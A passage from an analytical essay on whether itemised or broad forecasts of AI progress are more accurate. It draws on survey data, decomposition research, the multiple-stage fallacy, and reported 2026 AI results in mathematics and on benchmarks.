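If the group given hard tasks forecast a later date, that would show that the examples matter but not why, because unpacking, a ladder of dates and a changed idea of "every task" could each produce that result. Finding clearly no difference would be more informative. It would suggest that giving dates for a few hard examples has little effect on a forecast about every task, and would make it less likely that the questions about occupations produced most of the gap.

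The question order in 2016 and 2022 allows the opposite experiment. Everyone who forecast specific tasks in those rounds had already answered about either HLMI or FAOL, assigned at random. If going through the occupations had convinced people that AI progress in general will be slow, the FAOL group should also have given later dates for tasks such as folding laundry or proving theorems. If it only affected how they understood "all occupations", or made them keep one set of dates consistent, the two groups should give similar dates for the tasks. Several sections come before the task questions, and two of them show everyone the definition of HLMI, so a small effect might have worn off.

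AI Impacts has published the anonymised responses to the survey, but nobody appears to have published either comparison.

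## Is the broad forecast or the itemised one more accurate?

When two descriptions of the same event lead to different forecasts, at least one forecast is wrong, but the inconsistency doesn't show which. Unpacking an event may distort people's judgment, or their judgment may already have been distorted because they hadn't unpacked it. Support theory can't settle this, because it describes how judgments change with the wording, not which wording makes them more accurate.

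For AI, the two forecasts to compare are the 2023 survey's dates of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, every task) and 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL, every occupation), though both could be wrong.

### What a list repairs and what it distorts

The case for itemising is that people forget things. The students who saw a fault tree with missing branches barely raised their estimate for "all other problems", although they would surely have agreed that a faulty ignition can stop a car. A researcher who forecasts when HLMI will arrive without thinking of surgery has likewise left out something they would consider relevant if reminded of it.

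The case against the itemised forecast is that people tend to give an item too much weight once it is named. The physicians who judged four possible outcomes for the farmer with a heart attack gave probabilities that added up to 164%. Even without knowing how long such patients live, we know the true probabilities must add up to 100%, so the four estimates were off by at least 64 percentage points in total, an average of at least 16 per outcome.

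Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert forecasting, found the same problem in political forecasts. In exercises described in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts worked through scenarios for a country's future, such as the ways Canada might stay together or break up. Experts who unpacked the possible futures gave them probabilities that added up to well over 100%. The open-minded experts he calls foxes were usually the better forecasters, but they showed this effect more strongly, apparently because they could easily imagine many futures and so found too many of them likely.

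Dividing each probability by the total makes such forecasts coherent. The physicians' 14% for death in hospital, for example, becomes 14/164, or about 9%. This doesn't work for AI occupations, because their probabilities don't have to add up to any particular total.

Itemising can also produce a late date for "all occupations" through random error alone. Suppose ten occupations will all become automatable in exactly 40 years, and a forecaster's estimates are right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10 years. The latest of the ten estimates will average about 55 years. A forecaster who dates full automation by the slowest occupation is likely to pick one whose difficulty they have overestimated. Averaging many such forecasts doesn't help, because they all err in the same direction.

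A forecaster who doesn't unpack enough occupations may miss the one that is actually slowest and give a date that is too early. Unpacking can also make the date too late. If both errors occur, the true date is somewhere between the two forecasts.

### When breaking down an estimate helps

*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) studied estimates that people build by multiplying smaller ones. For example, someone who can't estimate how many nappies a country uses in a year may still be able to guess how many babies it has and how many nappies each baby needs. This method improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and very uncertain. Otherwise it often made estimates worse.

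Suppose an estimate is the product of four factors, and people typically get each one wrong by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 4. That is more accurate than a direct guess that is off by a factor of 10, but less accurate than one off by a factor of 3. If all four errors go in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 16.

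Breaking down an estimate works best when people know the parts much better than the whole. AI researchers know their own occupation well, but they may find it about as hard to judge when AI could do a surgeon's job as when it could do every job.

### Multiplying many steps

A long list of requirements can make an event seem almost impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, calls one version of this the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which a forecaster lists the stages that must all go a certain way, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them. His example is a 2015 article by the election forecaster Nate Silver, which listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At about 50% each, the chance of surviving all six came to about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

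One cause of the fallacy is forgetting that the probability for each stage should assume the earlier stages went well. Suppose a candidate faces six stages and is equally likely to be strong, with a 95% chance of surviving each stage, or weak, with a 20% chance. The chance of surviving the first stage is 57.5%, and using that figure for all six stages gives about 4%. But a candidate who survives the first stage is probably strong and will probably survive the next. The correct answer is half of 0.95⁶ plus half of 0.2⁶, or about 37%.

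People are also reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%. Six stages at 95% each multiply to 74%, while six at a cautious-sounding 80% multiply to 26%. A list of stages may also leave out other routes to the same result.

These are good reasons to be careful with the numbers, but they don't show that listing stages is a mistake. By the rules of probability,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

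so a forecaster who gets each term right will get the right product. Refusing to multiply leaves people open to the conjunction fallacy. Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2% was wrong either, because events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. And if any long argument with a low answer counts as a fallacy, nobody can ever show that an event is unlikely because it needs many things to happen.

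In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith conditioned each step of his argument on the earlier ones. He gave the six steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Even so, raising each of the first five by 10 percentage points would bring the result to 12%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

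The AI researchers who answered about occupations don't seem to have multiplied probabilities, since their median date for FAOL was almost the same as their median for one of the last occupations to be automated. But they may have made the conditioning error in another way. In 2016, their median date for FAOL was 40 years after their median for the automation of AI research. Once machines can do AI research better and more cheaply than people, they can help to automate the remaining jobs. A respondent who dates each job independently will miss this and give too late a date for the last one.

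### A Millennium Prize problem

Only one of the 39 specific tasks in the 2023 survey, solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, got a later date than HLMI. Grace and colleagues report a 50% date 27 years away for this task and 24 years away for HLMI. The question described a system that gets a list of open problems, "such as the Millennium Prize problems", and must "solve one without more input from humans". People had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems by the time of the survey.

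Forecasting a later date for a single task than for "every task" looks like another breach of monotonicity. It may not strictly be one, because HLMI only requires machines to outperform human workers, and a machine could in principle do that on a problem no human can solve without solving it either.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. He had worked on it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which computers can check mathematical arguments. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certifies that the proof is correct. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs checked the exported proof.

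However, this was not a solution "without more input from humans". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account, in which he guided Claude to the right setting before it "far outpaced me near the finish line". Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report of months of repeated, expert-guided work.

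A result from two months earlier fits the survey's wording better. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, produced by an internal AI system and formalised in Lean, that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI had the model try all six remaining Millennium problems, and up to 10,000 agents worked for about 88 hours. That is very close to being given a list of problems and solving one. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

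Two mathematicians, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, had been working on closely related problems with the help of OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools. OpenAI says its researchers and agents didn't see that work before its release, but accepts that its models may have improved partly through data from the two men's sessions with its products, stripped of identifying details. This matters much more for who gets the credit than for whether the forecast was too late.

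The survey's wording doesn't require a Millennium problem, since any long-standing problem on such a list would count. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of these as fully solved, and that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others within days, leaving more than 200 solved problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

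AI therefore reached the milestone about three years after the survey, not 27. By the survey's definition, it may have done so even earlier, because the survey asked only when a leading lab could build such a system within a year.

A more precise question didn't produce a much better forecast. Mowshowitz notes that the projected date for the Riemann hypothesis on Metaculus was in the 2040s as recently as July 2026, and still around 2035 just before the announcement. Many Metaculus forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026.

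One large miss is still weak evidence about itemised forecasts in general, because a forecast of an even chance by 2050 allows some chance of success by 2026. Checking only the distant milestones that have already arrived also creates a selection effect. A milestone forecast for 2050 can already have arrived early but can't yet have arrived late, so every forecast checked this way will appear too late.

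### Forecasts with a deadline

Forecasts of AI progress by a fixed date are a fairer test, because they can turn out too high or too low. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and members of the public for such forecasts.

In late 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader commented that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The 2026 forecast was equivalent to solving about two, so the 19-point miss amounts to about three problems.

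In April and May 2026, the panel forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of software task that an AI system can complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert needs. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. In 18 days, the figure had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

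Other itemised forecasts did much better. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025.

| Measure | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
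| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The revenue forecast was about half the real figure. So thinking about one item at a time doesn't always make people too pessimistic about AI. But these forecasters were unusual. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and many joined through the newsletter and social media posts of a group that follows AI progress closely, so their good results may have more to do with who they were than with the itemised questions.

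Epoch AI also found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later. People can evidently be good at forecasting benchmarks and still disagree by years about the broad milestone, because they disagree about how much benchmarks matter.

### From single items to the broad date

If machines reach individual milestones early, that is some reason to expect the broad ones earlier too. But 2047 could still be too late for HLMI, or too early if even one kind of task turns out to be much harder than the rest.

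Mathematics is also a special case, because a computer can check a proof. A system can try thousands of ideas and find out which work without harming anyone, whereas a robot surgeon can't practise on patients that way. The 2023 respondents gave 17 years for installing the wiring in a new house, and we can learn little about that from a proof about prime numbers.

The mathematical results are compatible with a long gap between AI doing tasks and AI doing whole occupations. AI has done the task that respondents dated last, but a mathematician's job also includes choosing problems and explaining why a proof works. The survey had a separate item for a system that routinely proves publishable theorems and comes up with the theorems itself. Respondents expected this in 22 years, five years earlier than solving a famous problem. The October results don't show that AI can do what this item describes,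 because the model was working on problems it had been given.

A question about occupations can still produce a date this century. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks involved. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and 2050 as the median year if so. Once the 20% chance that this doesn't happen is included, the overall probability reaches 50% around 2057. That is ten years after the survey's date for HLMI and almost sixty before its date for FAOL. The panel's question was easier because it left out physical work and the last tenth of tasks, but the panel also answered two and a half years later, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference mattered most.

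The early results in mathematics and programming count against some of the reasoning behind the 2116 date. Grace and colleagues sorted the occupations that respondents had named as likely to be among the last automated, and the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, ahead of healthcare practitioners with 56 and managers with 49. Respondents who based their FAOL date on slow progress in computer and mathematical jobs probably put it too late, unless some other occupation takes as long to automate as they expected those jobs to take.
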